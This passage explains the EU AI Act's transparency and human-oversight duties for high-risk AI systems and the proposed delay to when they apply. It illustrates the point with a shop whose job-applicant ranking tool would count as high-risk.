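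Article 13, on visibility, requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs. Under Article 14, on control, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, decide not to use it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on a machine too much.

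When the Act became law in 2024, these duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Deployers should check the current date for their kind of system.

The kitchen shop's chatbot and a tool that sets coat prices would not normally count as high-risk, but an AI system that ranked the shop's job applicants would. A manager who overruled that ranking could make the decision fairer or less fair, and the shop would need a record of the manager's reasons to find out which.
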